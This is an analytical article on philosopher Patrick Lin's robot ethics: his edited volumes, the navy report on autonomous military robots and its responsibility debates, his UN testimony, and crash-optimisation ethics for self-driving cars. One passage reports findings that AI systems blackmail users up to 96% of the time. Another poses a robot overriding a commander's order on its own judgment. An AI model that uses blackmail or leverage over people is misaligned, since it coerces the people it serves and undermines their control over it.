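# Patrick Lin on robot ethics, military robots and autonomous car crashes

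## Who Patrick Lin is and what he means by robot ethics

Patrick Lin is a philosopher who studies the ethics of new technologies, especially robots. He is a professor at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, where he directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. He helped to define robot ethics, the study of the moral, legal and social questions raised by building and using robots. His main contributions to the field are two edited books, *Robot Ethics* (2012) and *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), a 2008 report on autonomous military robots for the US Navy's research office, and essays on how self-driving cars should behave when they cannot avoid a crash.

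Lin studied philosophy at the University of California, first at Berkeley and then at Santa Barbara, where he took his doctorate. He began working professionally on technology in 2002, according to Lloyd's *Patrick Lin*, a profile for Cal Poly's magazine. The group began in 2007, after he came to Cal Poly, and first studied nanotechnology. It took up robots during the Iraq War. Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer at Cal Poly, recalled in Mustang News' *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences* that growing interest in military robots led Lin to work with him and George Bekey, a former engineering professor at the University of Southern California. The three wrote the navy report.

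Much of Lin's work since then has involved advising the people who make and buy the technology. During a sabbatical at Stanford in 2013–14, he advised the US Department of Defense, Google, Tesla, Nissan and the insurer State Farm, among others. According to NASA's biographical page, *Patrick Lin, Ph.D*, he has also worked with or briefed the CIA and the United Nations.

Lin's official biographies are undated, so it is hard to tell which posts he still holds in 2026. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists him as its director, and it announced a workshop on AI kitchens and robot cooks in Singapore for May 2026, the fourth in a series. CETE-P, a centre for technology ethics in Prague, gives the fullest account of his research. It lists him as leading two projects for the US National Science Foundation, one on cybersecurity in outer space and one on AI and robot ethics, and as a senior investigator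 on a Defense Department project about assessing the risks of military AI. Those grants may have ended since. He no longer advises the US National Space Council. His roles in Stanford's 100-Year Study on AI and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have apparently ended too, though NASA's older page still lists both as current.

### Robot, autonomy, ethics

In their navy report *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They had to write their own definition because none of the major robotics organisations they checked offered a clear one, and the international standard for industrial robots covers only reprogrammable manipulators that move on three or more axes.

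"Powered" excludes a sensor that drifts on the wind and drops its payload when a switch trips. "Acts" means exerting force on the physical world, which excludes a laptop. "Thinks" is the most important term. Lin and his co-authors mean that the machine makes some decisions without an outside controller, enough to appear to deliberate, whether or not it really chooses.

They apply the definition to two remotely controlled machines. A child's toy car doesn't meet it, because every turn the car makes depends on the child. The Predator, a US Air Force drone, does meet it because, although human operators mostly fly it, it makes some navigational decisions on its own.

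Both verdicts seem right, but the Predator counts as a robot because of how it navigates, while people decide whether it fires. Knowing that it is a robot therefore doesn't tell us who makes the decision to kill, which is what most critics worry about. There are also cases in between. If the toy car had a sensor that made it brake before a wall, it would sense and act, but whether it thinks would depend on whether braking is a decision or just another tripped switch, and the definition offers no way to tell. Lin and colleagues partly concede this, since they treat autonomy as a spectrum and admit that "autonomous robot" is strictly redundant, because on their terms every robot has some autonomy. They keep the phrase for machines that have more of it than usual.

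They define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, once someone has switched the machine on, for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation. They stipulate that programmers and designers don't count as external controllers, so a machine can be autonomous even if its program fixes in advance what it will do in given conditions. They reject a rival measure from Patrick Hew, of Australia's defence science organisation, which defines a machine's autonomy as the time it goes without checking back with a human. A landmine never checks back, so its autonomy is infinite on Hew's measure, and the three think it incoherent to credit an unthinking object with any autonomy at all. They deliberately leave free will, personhood and moral responsibility out of their definition.

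Lin and his co-authors acknowledge that they use "ethics" more broadly than academic philosophers do. For them it covers what people ought to do, but also social, political and cultural effects, and risks, such as who is responsible for a malfunction. This broad sense explains why so much of Lin's robot ethics looks like law or risk assessment. It is also part of why they see robot ethics as a new field, filling a gap between computer ethics and military ethics.

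### The moral theories and the trolley problem

The narrower, philosophical part of the subject uses a few standard theories. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures results by gains and losses in well-being and counts everyone's equally. It appeals to engineers because it turns a moral choice into a calculation that a machine could in principle do. The usual objection is that it permits doing something terrible to one person whenever that produces the best total.

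Deontology is the view that morality consists of duties or rules that people must follow regardless of the results. Immanuel Kant is its classic source, and a typical rule of his forbids using a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Conflicts between rules make them harder to program than they look.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character, and from what an honest, just or courageous person would do. Lin (2025) applies it to his own students in *Why We're Not Using AI in This Course, Despite Its Obvious Benefits*, where he asks what cheating with AI shows about a student's character and whether the student wants to be that person. The question is harder to apply to a machine, which may have no character, but it applies well enough to whoever designs one.

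These theories conflict over the trolley problem. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 version, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the driver may steer onto the other track, but that it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Either act would kill one person and save five, so the number of deaths can't explain why people judge them differently.

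One possible explanation is the distinction between killing and letting die. A surgeon who refuses to operate lets five people die, while a surgeon who operates kills someone, which many deontologists consider worse. The tram driver kills someone either way, so it is better to kill fewer. Judith Jarvis Thomson later complicated this explanation by giving the choice to a bystander at a switch. The bystander can let five people die by doing nothing or kill one by pulling the switch. Many people still say that pulling it is permissible, so the distinction can't be the whole explanation. Strict consequentialists think the distinction has no moral weight of its own.

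### Two volumes, five years apart

*Robot Ethics*, a 22-chapter book that Lin edited with Abney and Bekey for MIT Press, brought together a literature then scattered across journals, news articles and websites. In *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, Lin (2011) explained how each of the book's eight parts leads to the next. The book starts with a survey of the field, then turns to programming ethics into robots, which Lin called an intuitive way of controlling what they do. Military robots come next because war is the hardest case for this approach. Law and policy can also restrain robots, so the book then covers liability and privacy. Privacy leads to the home and to emotional bonds with robots, including sex, and then to robots as carers and servants. The last full part is about whether robots could ever deserve rights, and an epilogue follows.

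Lin wrote the first of them. Lin (2011) previewed a paper based on it in a post also headed *Robot Ethics*, which sorted the issues into three broad categories: safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. The navy report opens with worries that might fit under each. A robot that malfunctions or is taken over by hackers is a safety problem. Who answers for unlawful harm is a legal and ethical question. A country's greater readiness to go to war when fewer of its soldiers are at risk is a social effect. The boundaries are loose, and the same accident could easily belong under all three.

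The other contributors give their own views, and they disagree most sharply about robot lovers. David Levy argues that because people widely accept vibrators, an objection to sex robots would be anomalous. In the preceding chapter, Matthias Scheutz discusses experiments in which people reacted to a robot's presence as they usually would only to another human's. He warns that people's attachment to robots is one-way and that a company could exploit it, for instance by having the robot talk its owner into buying things. Blay Whitby adds that loving interaction among humans is good in itself, and that we should distrust anyone who wants to replace it with technology. The reviewers of *Robot Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Levy had missed the point about one-way bonds, and they seem right. Levy's analogy works only if a robot affects its user much as a vibrator does, and Scheutz's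 experiments are evidence that it doesn't.

For *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Ryan Jenkins, a Cal Poly colleague, replaced Bekey as an editor alongside Lin and Abney. Oxford University Press's catalogue page lists 24 chapters in four equal parts: moral and legal responsibility, trust between humans and robots, applications "from love to war", and the future of AI and robotics. Lin wrote none of the chapters. The editors deliberately changed their main case study from military robots to autonomous cars, which fill four of the six chapters on responsibility. War, which had its own part in 2012, now shares one with sex and the internet of things. The editors also sought contributors from outside the small circle that had started the field, and included AI because they believed that robotics and AI advance each other.

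In one chapter, Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that robots are not really moral agents, and that a robot's ethics should therefore be consequentialist. But they deny that this makes it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to build such robots. In the 2012 volume, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach held that robots working in everyday settings need a "functional morality", a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges. Both views could be true, but they give designers different guidance.

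In a more empirical chapter, Kate Darling asks whether designers should encourage people to treat robots as if they were persons. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, she thinks the answer depends on the setting, since it is probably bad if soldiers risk their lives to rescue a robot but perhaps good if patients feel more at ease with a robotic carer. Shannon Vallor and Bekey discuss a problem that barely arose for the first book, which is that with deep learning nobody may be able to say reliably why a system decided as it did.

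### Ethics before the backlash

Lin generally argues that ethicists should address a technology's risks early. His plainest argument for this is in the navy report. Every technology has benefits and risks, and the risks alone are not a reason to reject it. But developers who ignore the risks, or wait for the public to react, can provoke a backlash that stalls progress, as happened with genetically engineered foods. Lin and his colleagues wanted to raise the issues first, and they noted with some surprise that the Defense Department's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

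He made the point less tactically in 2021, telling Tanner in *Sleepwalking Into Our Future* that the world needs philosophers as "canaries in the coal mine". He said American regulators "want to see a victim first", while European regulators act sooner but risk stifling innovation.

A fair objection to this kind of ethics is that it helps the technology get adopted. The navy paid for the 2008 report, which was meant to guide research responsibly without encumbering it. The report also says that a backlash "serves no one's interests". That premise is weak, because if a weapon ought not to exist, a backlash that stops it serves the people it would have killed. Jenkins has compared the group to Switzerland for its neutrality, but in the same Mustang News article Abney hoped that these technologies "will be adopted safely", which assumes they will be adopted. Allen and Wallach faced a related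 criticism of their own work, and in their 2012 chapter they conceded that they may have fed the illusion that the dangers of AI have a technological fix.

However, Lin sometimes judges against the technology. He told Tanner that firing a microwave "pain ray" into a crowd seems unethical, because it targets civilians along with any combatants, and that tasers make police more willing to use force. At the start, the navy report leaves open whether the laws of war permit autonomous fighting systems at all. The objection therefore weakens the reason he and his co-authors gave in 2008 for starting early much more than it weakens the analysis they went on to produce.

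In 2021 Lin complained that AI often reduces ethical choices to "ethics by statistics". For example, a hiring system that learns from a company's past choices will repeat any discrimination in them. He set out his views at greater length in the August 2025 essay for his students. He wrote that nobody knows whether AI will fizzle like the Segway or upend education and work, and that he found both futures plausible. He advised students to build abilities that are hard to automate, because those will be worth having in either case. He compared the university to a gym, where sending a robot to lift the weights would defeat the purpose.

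In the essay, Lin grants that AI has large benefits, possibly including help with disease and climate change. He counts lost skills, lost jobs, energy use, surveillance and political manipulation among its risks. He also doubted that language models could reason, partly because they still failed at basic arithmetic, but AI's later results in mathematics have made that judgement outdated. He mentions findings that AI systems will blackmail users up to 96% of the time, and he is troubled by the "dangerous illusion of AI intention" that such behaviour creates. He sets aside doomsday scenarios in half a sentence, then says it takes "a gigantic leap of faith" to believe the opposite predictions of a life of leisure. He points out that these predictions often come from the companies selling AI and depend on policies, such as a universal basic income, that Americans may never accept.

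## Military robots: programmed conduct, responsibility and acceptable risk

Lin, Bekey and Abney completed *Autonomous Military Robotics*, their report for the Office of Naval Research, in December 2008 and released it in February 2009. Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach were paid consultants on it, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009). Many of its discussions of programming morality draw on Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, and Lin and colleagues credit Asaro for his contribution on legal responsibility. The report's arguments are therefore joint work rather than Lin's alone.

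### Better than a human soldier

Following Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, Lin and colleagues ask for a robot that behaves better in battle than human soldiers do, above all by committing fewer war crimes, not one that always does the right thing. They think this is a low standard, and they cite a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, and about one in ten reported needlessly mistreating a non-combatant. A robot has no fear, anger or wish for revenge, so it should commit fewer crimes of this kind.

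That seems right but incomplete, because the survey is mostly about cruelty, while a robot would typically fail by misidentifying its target. A robot could easily be less cruel than human soldiers but make more of these mistakes. In discussing risk, the authors therefore add that a robot should pose no more danger to civilians than human soldiers do.

One way to program such a robot is to give it rules. The best known are the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, with the earlier laws overriding the later ones. The first law forbids harming humans, which is what an armed robot is built to do. A robot could also break the law without detecting it, for example by serving a glass of water that it has no information is contaminated. A criminal could split a bombing among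 several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them recognises that it is helping to kill someone. A robot that sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier has to understand a great deal about the situation before it can apply the law.

A robot could instead calculate the results of each possible action and pick the best. But even short-term results are hard to forecast, and the robot may not finish calculating in time. This approach also faces the usual objection to consequentialism, that the best overall outcome might require executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

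The remaining option is to let the robot learn by trial and error, as a child does. But before anyone can reward good behaviour, they have to define it in terms a computer can use, which was the original problem. Learning also works best with one clear goal, and a robot with only its own experience has no rule to follow in a new kind of situation.

Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a hybrid modelled on virtue ethics, in which programmers fix some rules and the robot learns the rest. A good military robot would have a character that suits its role. It would be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies, and reliable at telling them apart. Since nobody in 2008 could build that, they settle for a "virtuous partial character" and restrict the robot to situations its character can handle. The laws of war and the rules of engagement take the place of a full morality. The robot may learn better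 ways to carry out its mission, but it must never be able to rewrite these goals.

The substitution has practical advantages. Lawyers and officers have already written the rules down, and an engineer who programs them doesn't have to decide which moral theory is true. However, the fixed core of the hybrid is now a set of rules, so the objections to Asimov's laws apply again. The authors partly see this. They ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if doing so also kills five civilians or causes $10 million in unnecessary damage. The robot may need an exact limit, which the rules don't supply. Whoever chose that limit would be making the kind of moral judgement that the laws of war were supposed to make unnecessary.

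### Discrimination, proportionality and a girl with a ball

Two requirements matter most once a war has begun. Proportionality forbids more force than the military goal needs. For example, an army may use artillery to drive an enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon. Discrimination requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and never to kill civilians intentionally. Civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend can be permissible if the goal is important enough and the attacker tries to minimise them. Arkin would go further and have attackers accept extra danger to themselves to spare civilians. He thinks this would be easier for robots than for people, because robots needn't protect themselves.

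Lin and colleagues expected discrimination to be the harder requirement. In their example, a robot enters a building known to harbour terrorists just as a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. They ask whether the robot would hold its fire. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her too, they note, and a robot may be less likely to because fear won't make it overreact.

Calmness helps only a shooter who can recognise a child. A frightened soldier could probably do so with another second to look, but a robot might still get it wrong however long it had. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, gave the example of a child who points an ice-cream cone at a patrol robot. Lack of fear would not stop the robot from mistaking the cone for a gun.

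The better argument for the robot is that if it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is sure, at the risk of losing only the machine. But the authors also note that military robots cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that an enemy who captured one intact could reprogram it. Both are reasons to let the robot defend itself, but the more it is allowed to do so, the smaller its advantage over a soldier.

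They consider some ways around the problem. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed robots that target only weapons, not the people holding them, though the robot would still have to tell a weapon from a cone. Commanders could also confine robots to a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. South Korea's sentry robot on the border with the North already relies on a similar presumption, since the army treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. These measures would probably reduce mistakes. But some civilians may be too old or ill to leave a kill box, and a robot there would not check whether a person is a civilian.

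### Who answers for a robot's crime?

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It does this because it has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. Sparrow asked whom we should try for this war crime.

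His argument starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies at least that much, and that killing them with nobody answerable treats them like vermin. He then considers who could be held responsible.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

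The commanding officer is a more natural choice to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. But once a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

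The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To be responsible, it would have to be capable of being punished, and so of suffering in a way that would move us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to war in place of a soldier, because its death would matter as much.

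Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult fully controls them but too immature to answer for what they do. Having a human approve every shot would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects that combat will become too fast for this and that enemies will attack the communication links. Lin and colleagues also thought it nearly certain that a human in the loop would soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency". More recently, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) raises a similar concern about speed, that military AI leaves commanders less time for judgement and may lead them to rely on its recommendations.

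The navy report replies to Sparrow that a military robot would have a "slave morality". It could choose means but not its own final goals, so it would lack autonomy in Kant's sense, and nobody could blame it for anything. A soldier who says he was only following orders has a poor excuse because he could have refused, whereas a properly programmed robot couldn't intentionally refuse. Responsibility therefore stays with the commander who chose to use this tool, unless a programmer or manufacturer is to blame for a fault the commander didn't know about.

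Much of this reply defends a claim Sparrow already accepts, that we can't blame the robot. His difficulty is with blaming the commander, and the reply reduces that problem without removing it. If the laws of war are among the robot's unchangeable goals, it won't bomb surrendering soldiers to avoid having to guard them, but it could still bomb them by mistake. It might have learned from earlier battles that groups who leave cover together are usually attacking, and so mistake the surrendering column for an assault. Its goals wouldn't have changed, it would have passed its tests, and the commander's order would have been lawful. Lin and colleagues say that machine learning doesn't threaten their view because the robot learns only means. But deciding which people to shoot is one of those means, and learning makes that decision unpredictable.

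They could answer that the commander is responsible for taking a risk. An officer who knows how often a robot misidentifies people and sends it out anyway is in much the same position as one who orders artillery fire near a village. Sparrow allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for their killings. So the disagreement depends largely on how well a commander can predict a robot's errors. I think the reply succeeds for a well-understood machine.

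The case for holding the officer responsible fails for a robot that keeps learning in the field, because the officer approved a different machine from the one that fired. Later in their survey of legal problems, Lin and his co-authors concede that naming the commander "may oversimplify matters", since a procurement officer or manufacturer may have let a badly tested design through.

Champagne and Tonkens offer another answer in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the robots do, so that nobody has the blame forced on them. But a person can agree to be punished without deserving it, and Sparrow was asking for someone who deserves it.

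The "slave morality" also fits awkwardly with another of the navy report's claims, that robots would be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders, since a robot that can't intentionally disobey seems unable to refuse an order. The two claims are compatible if the laws of war rank above the commander's orders, because a robot that refuses to shoot prisoners is then obeying a higher instruction. But that robot is a less straightforward tool. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders an attack on a house that harbours insurgents, and a robot that refuses because its sensors, which can see through walls, detect many children inside. They leave open whether the commander should defer to the robot and who would be responsible for what happened next. If the robot was wrong about the children, and the insurgents went on to kill a patrol, the commander could fairly say that the robot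 had overruled the order. It is hard to see how the commander's choice of tool settles responsibility in that case.

### The first-generation problem

In October 2007 a South African army semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues thought it naive to expect no more accidents of this kind. They use the term "first-generation problem" for the difficulty that people may discover a new machine's risks only when its first models cause harm. A company that sells internet software can accept this risk because it can fix most mistakes with an update, but the first sign of a mistake in an armed robot may be a death.

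The problem is awkward for them because they want to use objective evidence to decide which risks are acceptable. They reject leaving the decision to individual soldiers, partly because civilians would bear the risk without having agreed to it. But there is no objective evidence of danger until someone gets hurt. A remote kill switch doesn't solve this, since an operator would use it only after something had gone wrong.

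They propose testing in stages. A robot would start in artificial environments with no people, pass a series of harder tests, and encounter civilians only at the end. They would accept deployment once testing showed that the robot's mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

This is sensible, but it only partly solves the problem, as the authors nearly admit a few pages later. They say it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of errors, because battlefields differ from test sites and the software may run to millions of lines. The standard of average performance is also weak because a thousand robots with the same software will share the same fault, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. If one robot takes a girl with a ball for an attacker, the others probably will too, and an army might learn this only after deploying them all. The authors favour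 a gradual rollout, which would limit the damage if the first deployment were small.

### Easier wars

Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey also objected that robots would make wars easier to start, because leaders would have less fear of losing their own soldiers. Lin and colleagues reply that a just war must meet the same conditions whoever fights it, such as being a last resort and doing more good than harm. They add that the objection is too broad, since it would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine. They also suggest that an overwhelmingly powerful robot force might deter war, but grant that it might only start an arms race.

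The first reply fails because those conditions establish when leaders may fight, whereas the objection is that leaders will fight when they shouldn't. The comparison with armour is better, and it refutes the view that anything that makes war easier is wrong. A critic can still count easier wars as one drawback among others, and argue that this drawback is much greater for robots than for armour because robots could take soldiers off the battlefield altogether.

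Lin and his co-authors also thought that a ban by one country would mostly handicap that country, and that the dangers were not imminent enough to justify a pause in research. They considered the argument that the United States should develop the robots first because it holds the moral high ground, but observed that every nation thinks this of itself. They wrote that a solution would probably need new treaties. In their conclusions, they called target discrimination one of the most urgent problems and suggested, among other stopgaps, that the first robots carry only non-lethal or less-lethal weapons.

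### Lin at the United Nations

In April 2015, while several groups were campaigning against "killer robots", governments met in Geneva for five days to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, invited Lin to speak about human rights (Lin, 2015, *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*).

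In his testimony *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) examined the claim that these weapons are wrong even if they hit only lawful targets. The Martens Clause of 1899 requires armed conflict to respect "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Because killing is often legal in war, Lin suggested that the critics' real concern is human dignity. They say dignity requires accountability, a remedy for wrongful harm, and respect for the person who is killed.

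Lin thought that states could secure accountability simply by assigning a responsible party, which would make a remedy possible. But he added that this "may ultimately be unfair to that party". Sparrow had made the same objection to blaming the commander, and the 2008 reply had barely addressed it.

Respect is harder for a machine, because it can't reflect on the seriousness of killing. Lin answered that soldiers seldom do so either, and that nobody demands it of a bullet, a guided missile or a dog. The dog is a better comparison than the bullet, because a person has usually decided whom to fire the bullet at and can do the reflecting. Lin also suggested that the people who design and authorise the weapon could do the reflecting earlier, though he admitted that this is easier to propose than to enforce.

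Lin still took the idea of dignity seriously. In 2006 German courts struck down a law allowing the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and numbers. He used the case to show that it isn't absurd to put dignity above security. He was less sure that the case applied to autonomous weapons, which aren't meant to sacrifice innocent people, but he noted that a computer represents everyone it targets as numbers. He also offered a new argument against the weapons, that they might be too accurate, killing so reliably that deaths would exceed humanitarian guidelines. A machine with no life to protect may also have no need to shoot to kill.

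Lin didn't endorse a ban. He said that the critics' principles needed to be more precise, or they would amount to a "yuck" factor, and he warned that the same reasoning might condemn autonomous cars that choose whom to hit. But his position had changed since 2008, when he and his co-authors said that worries about affronts to dignity, without more detail, seemed to rest on the slippery-slope fallacy. In 2015 he called dignity a "persistent and principled challenge" that better technology might not remove.

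The U.S. delegation said at the Geneva meeting that any use of these weapons would have to comply with applicable law, as with any other weapon (*CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2015). In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) relied on the Martens Clause to argue at a UN General Assembly meeting that a new legally binding instrument was needed. Both American policy and the UN talks may have changed by late 2026.

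## Why programming a car for a crash is an ethical choice

Lin began writing about autonomous cars in 2013, with the essays *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, in Wired that July, and *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, in The Atlantic. His fullest treatment is an open-access book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), which other writers often date to 2015. TED-Ed released a short animated version, *The Ethical Dilemma of Self-Driving Cars*, in December 2015.

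The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some crashes are unavoidable, however good the car's sensors and software are.
2. When a crash is coming, neither braking nor handing control back to a person is always the best response.
3. So the car must sometimes select a course that harms one person or thing rather than another.
4. To select, it needs weights for how bad each outcome is, and science and engineering can't supply them.
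5. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making an ethical choice.
6. They make it in advance and without time pressure, so they carry more responsibility for it than a driver who reacts by reflex.

Lin expects software faults and hacking as well, but he means the argument to hold even for a car that works perfectly.

### Why the car can't just brake

A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. According to a 2025 lecture at the University of Illinois, a decent car travelling at 13 metres per second, or about 29 mph, needs 10 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child steps out eight metres ahead, braking alone won't prevent a collision.

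At half that speed the car would need only 2.5 metres. Many crashes are therefore unavoidable only at the speed someone chose for the car. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes a related complaint about the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which had said it had a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. The article calls instead for planning for a world in which no car does. This doesn't refute Lin's premise, since any moving car needs some distance to stop, but it does mean that part of the ethical choice comes well before the emergency.

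Lin argues against always braking because a hard stop can be dangerous on a wet road or when another car is close behind. He also objects to handing control back to the driver, because people can be slow to take over. Some simulator experiments suggested that a driver who has been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows only one or two seconds to react. Even a driver who took eight seconds would be too late, and a driverless taxi may have nobody to take control.

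The philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, disputes the point about braking. A tyre has limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for stopping. To avoid something within its stopping distance, the car would have to turn sharply at speed and might lose control. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option, because the car will never have enough information about its surroundings to justify the danger of swerving.

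This is a good reply to many of the scenarios in the literature, including one of Lin's, where a car must swerve into either a child or a grandmother. However, Davnall's main argument covers only cases with a single vehicle, and Lin's scenario with a driver close behind involves two. Davnall also reaches her rule by comparing the risks to everyone involved, which is the kind of judgement Lin says somebody has to make. If she is right, his question has a simpler answer than he suggests.

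### A deer on the road

Lin's chapter cites an estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. He treats a typical deer collision as a series of decisions.

An animal appears in front of a self-driving car. Whether there is time to hand control to the driver (there probably isn't) and whether the car can stop in time are questions of fact. But if a lorry is following closely, braking hard enough to miss the animal may cause a collision from behind, so the car's programming has to trade off one risk against the other.

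Whether a car should swerve to avoid an animal depends partly on the animal's size. Hitting a squirrel is safer than swerving violently around it, while hitting a deer or a cow may do more harm to the people in the car than spinning off the road. But Lin adds that dogs and cats have a special place in people's hearts and that the car should avoid them if possible. A dog and a raccoon of the same weight would do the same damage to the car, so if the car takes a bigger risk to miss the dog, someone has decided that the dog's life justifies the extra risk.

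In a country that drives on the right, a car that swerves right may end up in a ditch or against a tree. Lin thinks this decision is different when the car holds several children rather than one adult. If the car swerves left, it may meet oncoming traffic, and then the number of vehicles, their size and the people in them matter. If the car can't find these things out, the unknown risk may make swerving left the worst option. Lin also lists the state of the tyres, seat belts, dangerous cargo and the distance to a hospital as factors.

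A programmer would put all this into a cost function, a formula that assigns a cost to each possible action so that the car can choose the action with the lowest cost. Suppose braking hard would save a dog but carries a one in 50 chance of giving the driver behind whiplash, while braking gently would kill the dog and endanger nobody. If the car minimises expected cost, it should brake hard only if the dog's death counts for more than a fiftieth of a whiplash injury. Engineers can measure the chance of whiplash, but they can't use crash tests to determine how much a dog's death should count relative to the injury. A programmer who refuses to assign a cost to the dog's death still makes the choice, because the car will either brake hard or not.

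Programming a car to follow the law may not be enough. In The Atlantic, Lin gives the example of a branch that sticks out into the road. A human driver would drift over the double yellow line to get round it, but a law-abiding car might stop dead and cause a crash behind it. According to Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, Lin said some carmakers deny that ethics is a real problem while "making ethical judgment calls all the time", for instance about which objects the car will detect.

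### Is it targeting?

Lin calls this kind of selection crash optimisation, which means choosing the course likely to do the least harm when a collision is unavoidable. He says it closely resembles a targeting algorithm. A car programmed to protect its own passengers first should hit something light, such as a Mini Cooper or a motorcycle, while one programmed to protect everyone else first should hit something heavy and safe, such as a Volvo SUV. Lin thinks the second policy may be better, legally and ethically, because the owner of the autonomous car introduced the risk. But under either policy the program selects a class of vehicle to hit, and the people in those vehicles bear the burden through no fault of their own.

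The comparison with a missile is right that the car selects what to hit, but misleading about the aim. A missile fails if its target has gone, whereas a car that swerves towards a Volvo would do better if the Volvo weren't there. Lin relies on this distinction in The Atlantic, where he says that intending someone's death seems worse than merely foreseeing it. The point about consistency still holds. Panicking human drivers probably hit other vehicles more or less at random, but if thousands of cars ran the same program, Volvo drivers would face an ongoing extra risk, which needs a justification even if nobody wishes them harm.

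### Does planning make it worse?

If a startled driver swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, Lin thinks a prosecution would be unlikely, because the driver acted without forethought or malice. A programmer who wrote the same manoeuvre into a car a year earlier can't use panic as a defence. In the TED-Ed film, Lin says this looks more like "premeditated homicide", and in an NPR interview, *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, he calls it "pre-scripting the accident". He adds in his chapter that if the programmer never realised the deaths were possible, that could be gross negligence.

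Suppose a driver and a program make the same swerve in the same circumstances, and one person dies instead of three. If the swerve was right, the driver doesn't need an excuse, and it is hard to see why the programmer would. If it was wrong, only the driver can say there was no time to think. So planning takes away an excuse, but it doesn't make a right choice wrong. Premeditation makes a murder worse because the killer had time to reconsider an act that was already wrong. Hospitals write triage rules long before a disaster, and we normally think better of them for it.

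The charge of negligence is also hasty. A carmaker may foresee a type of accident, reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can and accept the remaining risk, as people who design roads and medicines do. In a more careful passage, Lin says only that programmers and carmakers take on the responsibility of making better decisions than startled drivers, a claim that is much easier to defend.

Planning for a crash exposes the choice to scrutiny and also turns it into a policy. A driver's bad reflex happens once, but the engineers' decision, as Davnall points out, applies to every car of that design. Planning may also change which policy is right. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, note that minimising expected deaths can seem more justifiable when writing the program than when judging what a driver did in an emergency. This might be because nobody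 knows in advance whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian, so a rule that reduces total deaths probably makes almost everyone safer. If so, planning can make it easier to justify a choice that kills someone. This reasoning is weaker for people who can predict that they will usually be the ones hit.

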